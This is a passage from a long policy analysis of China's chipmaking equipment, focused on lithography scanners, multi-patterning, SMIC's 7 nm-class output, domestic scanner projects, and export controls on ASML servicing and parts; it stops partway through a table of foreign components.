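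Even if controls speed up Chinese toolmaking, a fab without a foreign tool still has to wait for a Chinese replacement. The wait is short for a stripping tool but could be very long for high-end inspection. Yin Zhiyao, AMEC's chairman, said in May 2025 that his company's products covered 30 per cent of chip equipment categories. He hoped to cover 60 per cent of the high-end categories, with partners, in five to ten years. A product in a category can still be far from volume production.

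Competition among Chinese toolmakers could delay the replacement of foreign tools. Wang Zhiyue of the China Electronic Production Equipment Industry Association told Yicai that dozens of Chinese companies now make similar machines for every step. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) examined ten listed toolmakers. Nine of them increased their revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 per cent in the first half of 2026, but most of their gross margins did not improve. Thin margins leave less money for tools with few buyers and high development costs, such as advanced inspection machines. The state can make up the difference, but officials then have to choose which of many similar companies to back. Its main chip fund raised 344 billion yuan ($49 billion) for its third phase in 2024.

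## Lithography: what China can print with the machines it has and those it is building

Chinese toolmakers are furthest behind in lithography. China's advanced production lines use ASML immersion scanners, which the Dutch government has let Chinese fabs buy in large numbers.

### What limits a scanner's resolution

A scanner's resolution is the smallest feature it can print clearly. Engineers estimate it with this formula:

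resolution = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the resin, the photomask and the angle of the light. For a single exposure of evenly spaced lines, k1 can't go below 0.25.

Shorter wavelengths and larger numerical apertures both print finer lines. Air between the lens and the wafer keeps the numerical aperture below 1, and replacing the air with water allows 1.35. EUV scanners have a much smaller numerical aperture, but their light has a wavelength 14 times shorter.

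| | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193 nm | 13.5 nm |
| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| k1 in practice | About 0.27 | About 0.32 |
| Resolution | 38 nm | 13 nm |
| Closest lines, centre to centre | 76 nm | 26 nm |

The 38 nm figure comes from The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips*, and the EUV values come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The k1 values follow from these figures. The last row is double the resolution because each line needs an equally wide gap beside it.

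An immersion scanner has a resolution of only 38 nm, but it can print a 28 nm chip in one exposure per layer because the closest wires on the chip are about 90 nm apart.

### How multi-patterning gets to 7 nm and below

Fabs have two main ways to make lines closer together than 76 nm with an immersion scanner. One is to split a dense pattern across two or more photomasks. The scanner prints every other line, an etcher cuts those lines into the film, and the wafer goes back to the scanner for the lines in between. If the later lines land slightly off centre, one gap is too narrow and the next too wide.

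The other method, self-aligned patterning, needs only one exposure for the lines themselves. The scanner prints lines 76 nm apart, and a deposition tool coats them with a thin film. An etcher removes the film everywhere except on the sides of each line, and then removes the original lines. This leaves two thin walls for each original line, with the walls 38 nm apart. Repeating the process reduces the spacing to 19 nm. This method makes only parallel lines, so the fab needs extra exposures to cut them into a circuit. The spacing depends on the thickness of the film, so the fab also needs very precise deposition and etching tools.

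| Chip | Closest wires, centre to centre | Patterning needed with an immersion scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | About 90 nm | Single |
| TSMC's 7 nm | About 40 nm | Double |
| SMIC's newest process, N+3 | 32.5 nm | Quadruple |
| TSMC's 5 nm | About 28 to 30 nm | Quadruple |

An EUV scanner could print any of these wires in one exposure. Quadruple patterning with an immersion scanner could in principle match the wire spacing of TSMC's 5 nm process, so the optics do not rule out making 5 nm chips in China. The obstacles are cost, alignment and yield.

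A 7 nm chip takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV scanners and nine with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware. If each step takes a day, including its etching, deposition and cleaning, the extra 25 steps add almost a month to production. Engineers wait that much longer to learn whether a change to the process worked.

The industry's rule of thumb is that three immersion exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure and four cost more, according to Chris Mack, co-founder of the measurement-software company Fractilia, in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*. By this rule, EUV would be cheaper for SMIC's N+3 process.

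Alignment errors also add up. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives 2.5 nm as the alignment error of a current ASML immersion scanner. If two patterns are each misaligned with the layer below by up to that much, independently, the typical error between them is about 3.5 nm (the square root of 2.5² + 2.5²), more than a fifth of the width of a wire on SMIC's N+3 process. Mack pointed out that designers can leave more space around features to allow for such errors, but then each chip is bigger and fewer fit on a wafer.

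### How many scanners China has

Published counts of ASML's machines in China range from under 200 to 1,400, mostly because they cover different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | All ASML lithography and measurement machines installed in China in 2023 |
| 600 | ASML's target for worldwide production of DUV machines per year |
| 350 | Immersion scanners operating in China in 2026 |
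| 180 | Immersion scanners imported from 2021 to 2024 |
| 90 | Immersion scanners imported per year in 2024 and 2025 |

An ASML representative said the claim that China would have 600 DUV machines by 2025 was a mistranslation, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023). The 1,400 figure may also be unreliable because it comes from the same interview with ASML's China manager. It includes measurement tools and older scanners that cannot make advanced chips.

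The estimate of 350 comes from *Lithography War* by @lithos_graphein (2026), an anonymous author who claims 30 years' experience in chip lithography. The 180 figure in AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* is for "DUV machines", but it probably includes only immersion scanners. McGuire's purchase figures for 2021, 2022 and 2024 add up to 120 to 130 immersion scanners, so a total of 180 would leave 50 to 60 for 2023, which fits the steep rise between 2022 and 2024.

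Several sources support the figure of 90 a year. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) derives it for 2024 by applying China's estimated 70 per cent share of ASML's immersion sales to the 129 immersion systems ASML shipped. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new American think tank, told the podcast ChinaTalk that China imported about 90 in each of 2024 and 2025. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that ASML sold most of its immersion systems to China in 2024.

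Imports from 2021 to 2025 total about 270 scanners. The remaining 80 of the 350 would have arrived before 2021 or during 2026, which is plausible because Chinese fabs were using immersion scanners well before 2021.

Not all 350 machines are available for 7 nm chips. Some make memory or 28 nm chips, some are probably in foreign-owned fabs, and the oldest are less accurate. Brown says ASML's NXT:1980i, the model Chinese fabs can still buy with a Dutch licence, is good enough for 7 nm logic. He says it can also make the memory for HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, and perhaps some HBM3.

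### Scanners and chips for a 7 nm line

A rough calculation shows how many scanners a line making 10,000 wafers a month would need. It assumes that:

- a scanner is rated at 275 wafers an hour, the low end of the American Enterprise Institute's range for the type that China mostly bought in 2024
- it achieves 60 per cent of that rate over a month of 730 hours, because of maintenance, setup and test wafers, which gives about 120,000 exposures
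- each wafer needs between 34 and 80 immersion exposures.

The low figure is the number of DUV patterning steps given above. The high figure is the institute's count of all lithography steps on a 7 nm chip. It is too high because cheaper scanners can print the coarser layers.

A line processing 10,000 wafers a month needs three scanners at 34 exposures per wafer (340,000 exposures a month) and seven at 80 (800,000), not counting the spares a real fab would want.

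The number of good AI chips depends on the yield. The table again assumes about 60 of the largest chips per wafer.

| | 40 per cent yield | 80 per cent yield |
|---|---|---|
| Good chips per wafer | 24 | 48 |
| Good chips per month from 10,000 wafers | 240,000 | 480,000 |

Insiders expect Chinese lines to yield 40 per cent. A fab that raised its yield from that level to 80 per cent would double its output of working chips without buying another scanner.

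A reported yield doesn't show how good a fab is unless the size of the chip is known, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, a 40 per cent yield on a chip of 858 square millimetres means about 0.11 defects per square centimetre. A phone processor of 120 square millimetres would have a yield of about 88 per cent on the same line. Chip designers can also make some faulty AI processors usable by switching off the damaged part, which raises the yield.

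The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 90 or so scanners China bought in 2024 could sustain several million 7 nm-class wafers. At 80 exposures per wafer, they could process 2.7 million wafers a year if they all ran constantly at their rated speed, or 1.6 million at 60 per cent of that speed. Huawei would need far fewer wafers for its reported target of 1.6 million AI chip dies in 2026. At 24 good dies per wafer, it would need about 67,000 wafers a year, or 5,600 a month, which would occupy two to four scanners.

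Scanner time is therefore unlikely to be limiting Huawei's output now. Yield and the supply of other tools and high-bandwidth memory are more likely limits.

### What SMIC makes now

SMIC has made 7 nm chips since 2022. It is the only Chinese contract chipmaker that mass-produces them, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, although Hua Hong is preparing a 7 nm line. Huawei depends on SMIC for its Ascend processors, including the current Ascend 950, and the AI chip designer Cambricon depends on it too. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) counts 15 companies competing for SMIC's 7 nm output.

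SMIC has only recently had to supply Huawei's AI chips on a large scale. The American Enterprise Institute says most of the 800,000 Ascend processors Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 used dies that TSMC had made before sanctions cut Huawei off. SMIC's record revenue of $3.01 billion in the second quarter of 2026 is weak evidence that it is now making many more AI processors. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the extra demand came mostly from other chips used around AI systems, such as power-management parts. SMIC's utilisation rate of 93.7 per cent is also weak evidence, since it covers all the company's lines, old and new.

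The best evidence of what SMIC can print is Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes on its N+3 process. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis dismantled one and found that its closest wires were 32.5 nm apart. The equivalent distance on 18A, Intel's newest process, is 36 nm, which led to headlines that SMIC had overtaken Intel.

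Transistor density depends on more than wire spacing. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí*. That is slightly more than TSMC's 6 nm process, a refinement of its 7 nm one, and 38 per cent less than Intel 18A. Shilov (2026) adds in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* that N+3 doesn't match the speed or efficiency of modern processes. N+3 therefore belongs at the advanced end of the 7 nm class, even though its wire spacing is closer to that of a 5 nm process.

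SMIC is also developing a 5 nm process. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that it costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and has a yield as low as 20 per cent. For chips of the largest size, a 20 per cent yield would produce half as many working chips per wafer as a 40 per cent yield, unless the denser process let designers make the chip smaller.

David Dai, an analyst at Bernstein, believes that SMIC cannot shrink its chips further with its present tools. Further shrinking is physically possible, because quadruple patterning can print lines closer together than those on N+3. Dai's claim is more convincing if it is limited to chips that SMIC could sell in volume, since N+3 already requires quadruple patterning on its densest layers and every further reduction leaves less room for alignment errors.

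### Chinese scanners

China has several overlapping scanner projects, and the public evidence for them is mostly anonymous reports.

SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment), founded in 2002, is the oldest Chinese scanner maker. It has steadily sold simple scanners, nearly all for packaging finished chips. Its most advanced listed machine, the SSA600, uses 193 nm light without water and has a resolution of 90 nm. AI Futures Project says SMEE built a prototype in 2011 and has not sold the machine commercially, while Tom's Hardware describes it as in mass production in 2025. Both could be true if SMEE built machines that no commercial fab used.

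In 2023 SMEE announced an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips, the SSA/800, which no fab is known to have used. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a scanner whose model number included "800". This was rumoured to be the 28 nm machine, but its specified resolution was 110 nm and its specified alignment error was 15 nm, far short of what 28 nm chips need.

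AMIES took over SMEE's packaging business in 2025. Its machines print the relatively coarse connections between finished chips and their packages, so its sales are not evidence that China can print transistors.

Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of SiCarrier, has moved faster than SMEE. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner for 28 nm chips and aimed to use it on production lines from 2027. The newspaper compared the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which dates from the late 2000s. Neither SMIC nor Yuliangsheng has published test results.

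The newest company is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, which has two state-owned shareholders and 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital. In July 2026 the news site The Information reported that a state-backed Shanghai company would build about five immersion scanners that year and roughly 20 in 2027. Reuters then identified the company as Aishengna, in a report The Straits Times published as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Reuters' single source said Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and that its machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's.

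DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) went further, reporting that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that trials at 28 nm had begun. Nobody has shown the machine in public or given its speed or alignment error. Five machines hardly amount to "mass production", since ASML sold 131 immersion scanners in 2025. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and delays in getting them have limited output. James's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also supply less than 1 per cent of the light-sensitive resin for immersion scanners.

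In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government project had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The team used parts from older ASML machines and second-hand markets, and sources told Reuters that building the machine would have been almost impossible without former ASML employees. Huawei coordinates the work, which involves more than 3,000 researchers.

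Chinese laboratories have published some results for EUV light sources. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. With less light, a scanner takes longer to expose each wafer. Another group, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, converts 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into usable light, but a commercial machine needs roughly 5.5 per cent. A production scanner also needs extremely accurate mirrors, a suitable resin and a way of keeping patterns aligned at speed.

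### Could an all-Chinese line make only 90 nm chips?

In his November 2025 testimony, McGuire based his claim about all-Chinese fabs on a newspaper article about AMIES. The 90 nm figure matches the resolution of SMEE's SSA600.

For machines that a Chinese fab could order at the time, McGuire's assessment was fair and possibly generous, since the SSA600 had little commercial use. But 90 nm was not a physical limit, because a fab can also use double patterning with a dry scanner if its alignment is good enough. SMIC had also started testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner two months before the testimony.

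The claim has become weaker since then. If Aishengna's machines work as reported, an all-Chinese set of tools could print the layers of a 28 nm chip in single exposures. A line would still need Chinese coating, implantation and inspection tools good enough for 28 nm, which are the other weak steps. There is no public evidence that anyone has produced 28 nm chips in volume on such a line. For late 2026, it is therefore safer to say that nothing finer than 90 nm is in proven commercial production on such a line than to repeat McGuire's statement about what China could make.

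### When Chinese scanners might be ready

Forecasts for Chinese scanners differ by more than a decade, partly because forecasters have different milestones in mind.

| Forecast or target | Immersion scanners | EUV scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's 2015 roadmap | Production in China before 2025 | Production in China before 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
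| The bank UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production in two to five years | Unlikely within a decade |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale commercial use at 7 nm between 2032 and 2038 | Large-scale commercial use at 5 nm between 2037 and 2044 |

CSIS gives the roadmap's deadlines, and TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports the UBS forecast. The government aims for the Shenzhen prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic.

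AI Futures Project bases its dates on how long ASML and its customers took to reach 7 nm production. The industry's first DUV research tool appeared in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production with immersion scanners in 2018. Adding those 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. The project's other method matches Chinese machines to ASML's. If Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was equivalent to an ASML machine of 2007, and China also needed 11 years to go from that machine to 7 nm production, it would get there in 2036. Both dates rely on the history of one company, and they shift by several years depending on the starting point.

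China could develop lithography machines faster than ASML did because it knows which approaches worked. For example, ASML tried xenon in its EUV light source before switching to tin, and Chinese engineers can start with tin. They can also hire former ASML staff and take apart the machines they own. But Chinese optics and resin suppliers have much less experience than ASML's, and fabs have been reluctant to risk wafers on Chinese scanners. AI Futures Project advises paying more attention to whether fabs use Chinese scanners in production than to announcements.

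The UBS and AI Futures Project forecasts are compatible. UBS expects Chinese toolmakers to build immersion scanners in volume, which could mean machines for 28 nm chips, while AI Futures Project forecasts large-scale 7 nm production. Their EUV forecasts also agree. According to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, UBS analysts judged from patents that China's light source and laser technology was about as mature as ASML's 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV tools. At the same pace, counting from 2026, China would reach mass production in 2041. Patents are an uncertain guide because a company can patent a design long before it works, or keep a working one secret.

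@lithos_graphein thinks a competitive Chinese immersion scanner by 2030 is out of the question. He argues that Nikon's scanners are as good as ASML's and Nikon still can't get them into advanced fabs, so a newcomer would have little chance. Nikon had only 1.3 per cent of the immersion market in 2024, which supports his point that ASML is hard to displace. But Nikon's customers could buy from ASML, while a Chinese fab that lost access to ASML's machines would have a much stronger reason to accept a worse one.

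### Could continued imports bring China near parity?

In *DUV Immersion Lithography: The Foundation of US AI Compute Advantage* (2026), Nick Brown makes the most ambitious case for limiting China's supply of scanners. He told ChinaTalk that Washington can stop chip sales to China or cut off its remote access to American data centres, but has little control over chips that China makes for itself. He therefore tried to estimate how many AI chips China could make if it learned to make its own etching and deposition tools and lithography were its only constraint.

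Brown thinks that if China gets no more scanners, it could not match American AI chip production at any time up to 2035. Even if it used every scanner it has for AI chips, he estimates its output would be roughly a tenth of America's. If China keeps importing about 90 scanners a year, he sees scenarios in which it nears or even reaches parity within ten years, though he does not present this as likely. American production would have to level off while China sped up its own and gave priority to AI.

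His assumption that lithography will be the last bottleneck is reasonable, given how far Chinese scanners trail other Chinese tools. It makes the case without imports more convincing, because any other shortage would lower China's output further, but it makes the case with imports less convincing, because extra scanners would not help a fab that lacked inspection tools or high-bandwidth memory.

The estimate of a tenth depends heavily on how much American production grows. On the assumptions used above for a 7 nm line, 350 scanners could expose about 530,000 wafers a month at 80 exposures per wafer. At 24 good chips per wafer, they would produce about 150 million chips a year. If making memory took half the scanner time and each chip did a fifth of the work of an H100, the Nvidia processor that analysts use as a common measure, China would make the equivalent of 15 million H100s a year.

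Aqib Zakaria, who co-hosted the ChinaTalk interview, put the American stock at more than 30 million H100 equivalents. The hypothetical Chinese output would therefore be far more than a tenth of what the United States now adds in a year. Brown's result makes sense if American production grows several times over by 2035, or if many of the scanners in China are not good enough for 7 nm. Diverting all the scanners is also unrealistic, because it would shut every Chinese line that uses them to make 28 nm chips or ordinary memory.

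Imports alone would not produce the near-parity scenario. Importing 90 scanners a year for ten years would raise China's stock from 350 to 1,250, about 3.6 times the present number. If the present stock can make a tenth of American output, the larger one could make about 36 per cent. If only half of today's scanners can make 7 nm chips, while all the new ones can, the usable stock would grow about sixfold and output would reach about 60 per cent of the American level. China would need better yields, better chip designs or slower American growth to make up the rest.

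China may already be buying fewer scanners than Brown assumes. Tom's Hardware reports that the country's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025 and 20 per cent in 2026. Because ASML's total sales are growing, its sales to China have fallen less sharply in euros. If those shares applied to all of ASML's revenue, which is expected to be €44 billion in 2026, sales to China would drop from about €10.8 billion in 2025 to €8.8 billion in 2026. If scanner imports fell in proportion to those sales, to a little over 70 a year, China's stock would reach about 1,080 after ten years, and the same calculation would put Chinese output at about 31 per cent of America's.

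## Keeping restricted machines running: service, spare parts and components

China's approximately 350 immersion scanners are useful only while they stay accurate. Toolmakers support a machine for as long as the customer runs it, and ASML and other allied companies still do this at advanced Chinese fabs. Governments cannot take back the machines China has bought, but they could cut off the engineers, software and parts that keep them running. Chinese toolmakers also depend on foreign suppliers for components in the tools they sell as replacements.

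### What a tool needs after installation

A fab's own technicians do most of the routine work, such as cleaning chambers, running test wafers and correcting small drifts in temperature, gas flow or alignment. They turn to the toolmaker for major parts, upgrades and faults they cannot trace, so toolmakers station engineers at large customers' sites. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how the machines work.

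| What the tool needs | Who usually provides it | What the fab loses without it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and calibration | The fab's technicians, with the toolmaker's procedures and software | Accuracy and yield, as the machine drifts | Days or weeks |
| Consumable parts, such as seals, filters and the ring around the wafer in an etcher | The toolmaker or independent parts makers | The use of the machine | Weeks or months after stocks run out |
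| Major parts, such as a scanner's laser or wafer stage | The toolmaker | The use of the machine | When the part fails, which may take years |
| Software updates and remote diagnosis | The toolmaker | Improvements, and help in tracing faults | Little effect at first |
| Field engineers | The toolmaker | Quick repairs, and help setting up new machines | At once on a new line, gradually on an old one |

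Slow repairs can greatly reduce output. A machine that breaks down ten times a year is out of use for 3 per cent of the year if an engineer on site fixes each fault in a day, and for 19 per cent if the fab's own staff need a week each time.

Etchers need new parts more often than scanners do, because the plasma wears away the parts around the wafer. Those parts are fairly simple, and a fab can often buy copies. Few companies can make scanner parts. Lithos Graphien wrote in *Lithography*, a 2024 ChinaTalk article, that ASML's immersion scanners often run for months without maintenance and for much longer before they need a spare part. The author is probably the same person as @lithos_graphein, because the pen names are almost the same.

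A scanner can lose accuracy long before it stops working. If its alignment error rose from 2.5 to 3.5 nm, the typical error between two patterns would rise from 3.5 to about 5 nm. That is nearly a third of a wire's width on SMIC's N+3 process but about a ninth on a 28 nm chip, so poor maintenance would hurt the most advanced production lines first. Fabs can compensate by measuring more often and by stripping and re-exposing bad wafers, as Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* explains, but both take up machine time.

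### After the American engineers left

According to McGuire, the October 2022 controls led all American companies to halt both on-site and remote support at advanced Chinese fabs.

Production continued after the withdrawal. SMIC was already making 7 nm chips in 2022, and it has since developed the denser N+3 process and used it to make a chip for a Huawei phone. YMTC, whose NAND was also past the American threshold, is planning its fourth fab. Both did this using many American machines without support from the manufacturers, apart from whatever BIS licensed.

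There is no public figure for how much output or yield the fabs lost. Poorly maintained American tools may partly explain SMIC's low yields, but multi-patterning also lowers yield, and outsiders cannot separate the two effects. The fabs also had trained staff, could buy Japanese machines when they expanded, and kept the support of allied toolmakers.

Fujian Jinhua nearly went out of business after its 2018 listing. It was still setting up its first fab, when a chipmaker most needs toolmakers' engineers to install machines and get them working together. SMIC, by contrast, had run its lines for years. The two cases suggest that losing service can stop a new fab within months, while an established one may keep running for years with some loss of performance.

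Neither case shows what would happen if ASML left. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that allied companies still had staff on site at advanced Chinese fabs, including SMIC's and Huawei's, and that their governments largely did not restrict this work. American rules do limit some of it. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the company could service certain restricted systems "but not with U.S. content", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. He said this affected a limited number of machines. The ban on U.S. content could matter for the laser, because one of ASML's two main laser suppliers is its Californian subsidiary, Cymer. The other, Gigaphoton, is Japanese.

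### What needs a Dutch licence

The Dutch rules cover parts and know-how as well as whole machines. The current list dates from November 2025, when the government replaced the old one in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). It moved the most accurate immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i and later models, to the European Union's common list of dual-use goods. The next tier, which includes the NXT:1970i and 1980i that most Chinese advanced lines use, stayed on the Dutch national list. For that tier, an exporter needs a licence to send any of the following outside the EU:

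- parts and accessories specially designed for the scanner
- software specially designed for its development, production or use
- technology necessary for its development, production or use
- equipment that raises the number of wafers it processes per hour by 1 per cent or more.

The last item covers upgrades, so a kit that adds three wafers an hour to a scanner rated at 275 needs a licence. The national list also includes software for computational lithography, which fabs use to adjust photomask patterns so that they print correctly.

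The list does not mention an engineer's labour. Lithos Graphien concluded in 2024 that the Netherlands licensed only physical goods, so ASML could go on servicing machines after its parts licences expired. The Dutch foreign ministry soon gave a broader interpretation, saying that servicing "is vetted under the licensing requirement" and that this includes parts, software and technology (Taipei Times, 2024). Together, the list and the statement seem to allow some work without a licence, such as a local engineer fitting a general-purpose part that is already in China, but not work that requires ASML's restricted manuals or diagnostic software.

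Servicing can continue under a licence requirement. In 2024 Bits&Chips relayed a Bloomberg report that the Netherlands would let ASML's licences for maintaining its best immersion scanners lapse at the end of that year. The ministry then indicated that it planned no extra restrictions on servicing. McGuire's description of allied staff at SMIC dates from almost a year after the supposed lapse. McGuire and the ministry could both be right if officials have been granting licences, but public reports do not show clearly how many they have granted, or for which fabs.

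### Would the scanners stop without ASML?

In one part of his testimony, McGuire says that China likely could not keep operating its DUV machines without ASML's servicing. Elsewhere he makes the weaker claim that restrictions on servicing would likely degrade China's advanced production. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, at least for the first few years.

In 2024 Lithos Graphien expected machines cut off from parts to run "well into 2025 and perhaps beyond" before eventually becoming an "idle boat anchor". Hardwareluxx, summarising the 2026 LithoWar article, also says production would not stop at once, because Chinese fabs have trained staff, maintenance procedures and stocks of parts. The size of those stocks is not public, but fabs have had reason to stockpile since at least 2024, when Lithos Graphien predicted they would.

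A fab can also take parts from one scanner to keep another running. The table shows how many of China's NXT:1980i machines would still work if a fixed share failed permanently each year. It starts from 270 machines, the Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimate in the Tom's Hardware article *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. The failure rates are invented, because no large fleet of immersion scanners has ever lost its maker's support.

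| Share failing each year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 243 | 197 | 159 |
| 20 per cent | 216 | 138 | 88 |
| 40 per cent | 162 | 58 | 21 |

Huawei's reported 2026 target for AI chip dies would occupy two to four scanners. Even in the worst case, enough scanners would remain to meet it, provided that they were sufficiently accurate and SMIC could get them. Withdrawing service would therefore do more to limit China's expansion than to stop Huawei's present production. Memory makers could suffer sooner. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT expects to process around 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020, and that its newer DRAM depends on multi-patterning with immersion scanners.

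Replacement parts are harder to find for scanners than for most tools. NL Times reported in 2024 that only ASML and Nikon still made DUV machines and parts for them, while Canon made only parts. A part designed for a Nikon or Canon machine would not normally fit an ASML one. The official second-hand market is small. ASML reported selling 27 used lithography systems of all types worldwide in 2025, compared with 300 new ones.

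Unofficial supply is larger than these figures suggest. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times found that SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers had been using reverse-engineered and grey-market components to improve the alignment of their ASML scanners. The team behind the Shenzhen EUV prototype also used parts from older ASML machines. This is good evidence that Chinese engineers can open these machines and fit new parts without wrecking them, but not that they can replace a lens or a laser, or keep hundreds of scanners matched to one another.

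A less reliable, unconfirmed story suggests the opposite. Zuhair writes in *Chinese Technicians Boldly Tried to Reverse Engineer ASML's DUV Machines* that technicians took a scanner apart, could not fix it and called ASML for help.

If a ban on parts covered only advanced fabs, some parts would still reach them. ASML would go on supplying ordinary Chinese fabs, and Lithos Graphien says that most parts are common to restricted and unrestricted models. To enforce the ban, officials would have to know where each part ended up. Lithos Graphien thought ASML could do this, because it keeps track of every scanner and the machines send data back to its factory. But fabs have fitted grey-market components despite that monitoring.

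Beijing could make it costly for ASML to withdraw service. Under decrees that China issued in 2026, a foreign company can face severe penalties if it abandons a contract because of another country's sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML would have to break either its service contracts or the new control. IO+ puts ASML's service revenue from China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year and its total Chinese sales at up to $9 billion, all of which Beijing could threaten.

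### The LithoWar argument

@lithos_graphein agrees that ASML's service matters but thinks the West should keep providing it. He opposes the MATCH Act, whose Senate version would end servicing. He argues that if ASML has to leave, its contracts will no longer protect the machines. Chinese companies could then take them apart, and Aishengna, the state-backed scanner maker, could use what they learned. He values the 350 scanners at more than $25 billion, or about $71 million each. That is within the $60 million to $80 million range Nick Brown gave ChinaTalk for DUV machines, so the estimate treats old scanners as though they were new.

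He considers the data from the machines more valuable than the hardware. A scanner constantly records its own errors, and ASML uses those records to improve later models. The fabs cannot see much of this data. He says a Chinese toolmaker that gained access to it could improve its own machines in the same way and eventually build the scanners that China cannot buy. He also believes that selling China some immersion scanners keeps local rivals out, because no fab will risk wafers on a worse machine while it can use ASML's.

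Parts of this argument are convincing. A fab that opens a scanner today risks losing ASML's support, and that deterrent would disappear if ASML withdrew. Withdrawal would also put ASML's Chinese engineers out of work at the same time, and there is a precedent for staff taking knowledge with them. ASML accused a Beijing company, Dongfang Jingyuan, of potentially stealing its trade secrets, and its lawyer told a Californian court in 2018 that a former ASML engineer had set up that company and an American firm a month apart, according to CSET. ASML would also stop receiving monitoring data from disconnected scanners, which could help officials identify the fabs that use them heavily.

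The argument is weaker on how much China would learn. Chinese fabs already modify ASML scanners while ASML services them, so its presence has not stopped them from opening up the machines. Engineers can measure a lens without learning to polish one to the same accuracy. Tom's Hardware reports that Zeiss of Germany has been ASML's only supplier of projection optics since 1983, and names precision optics and lasers as areas where Chinese suppliers are thought to be weak. Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators also consider an immersion scanner exceptionally difficult to reverse engineer. War on the Rocks argues that copying an EUV machine does not pass on the experience needed to integrate and maintain it.

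There is little public evidence about the machine data. If fabs cannot see it, a Chinese company would first have to extract and interpret it, perhaps with the help of former ASML staff. Hardwareluxx finds the reasoning plausible but says it is uncertain how long Chinese companies could run the scanners on their own and how quickly they could use what they learned.

McGuire and @lithos_graphein are largely describing different periods. Output from the installed scanners would probably fall within a few years of ASML's departure, and any gain to a Chinese scanner maker would come later. Someone who expects AI to be decisive before the early 2030s will give more weight to the fall in output. @lithos_graphein does not expect that, and says time favours Washington because China's present chips will become obsolete.

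His objection applies most strongly to cutting off service, and governments could ban new sales without doing that. ASML's engineers would then stay in China, and the number of its machines there would stop growing. A sales ban would still give fabs more reason to try Chinese scanners, but SMIC is already testing one, and the Chinese government already presses fabs to buy local tools. The American Enterprise Institute nevertheless recommends restricting both sales and servicing, and the Center for Technology and Statecraft would cut off parts and maintenance only at advanced fabs.

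Lithos Graphien suggested another option in 2024. ASML could send out a software update that made restricted scanners less accurate but still able to print older chips, and reverse it if policy relaxed. However, a fab could refuse the update or disconnect the machine, and one reader pointed out that Chinese engineers might undo the update.

### Foreign components inside Chinese tools

Chinese etchers and deposition tools are built partly from bought components. Radio-frequency generators power the plasma, pumps maintain the vacuum, valves control the gases, and ceramic parts hold the wafer and withstand the plasma. The table lists leading suppliers. The last column is a judgement, because toolmakers rarely disclose which suppliers' parts they use in which machine.

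| Component | American suppliers | Allied suppliers | What Chinese companies can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner optics | None of importance | Zeiss, Nikon | Optics for older scanners; nothing proven at 28 nm |
| Scanner lasers | Cymer | Gigaphoton | Lasers for dry scanners; immersion models unproven in volume production |
| Vacuum pumps | Few for dry pumps | Edwards, Ebara, Pfeiffer | Pumps for many ordinary steps |
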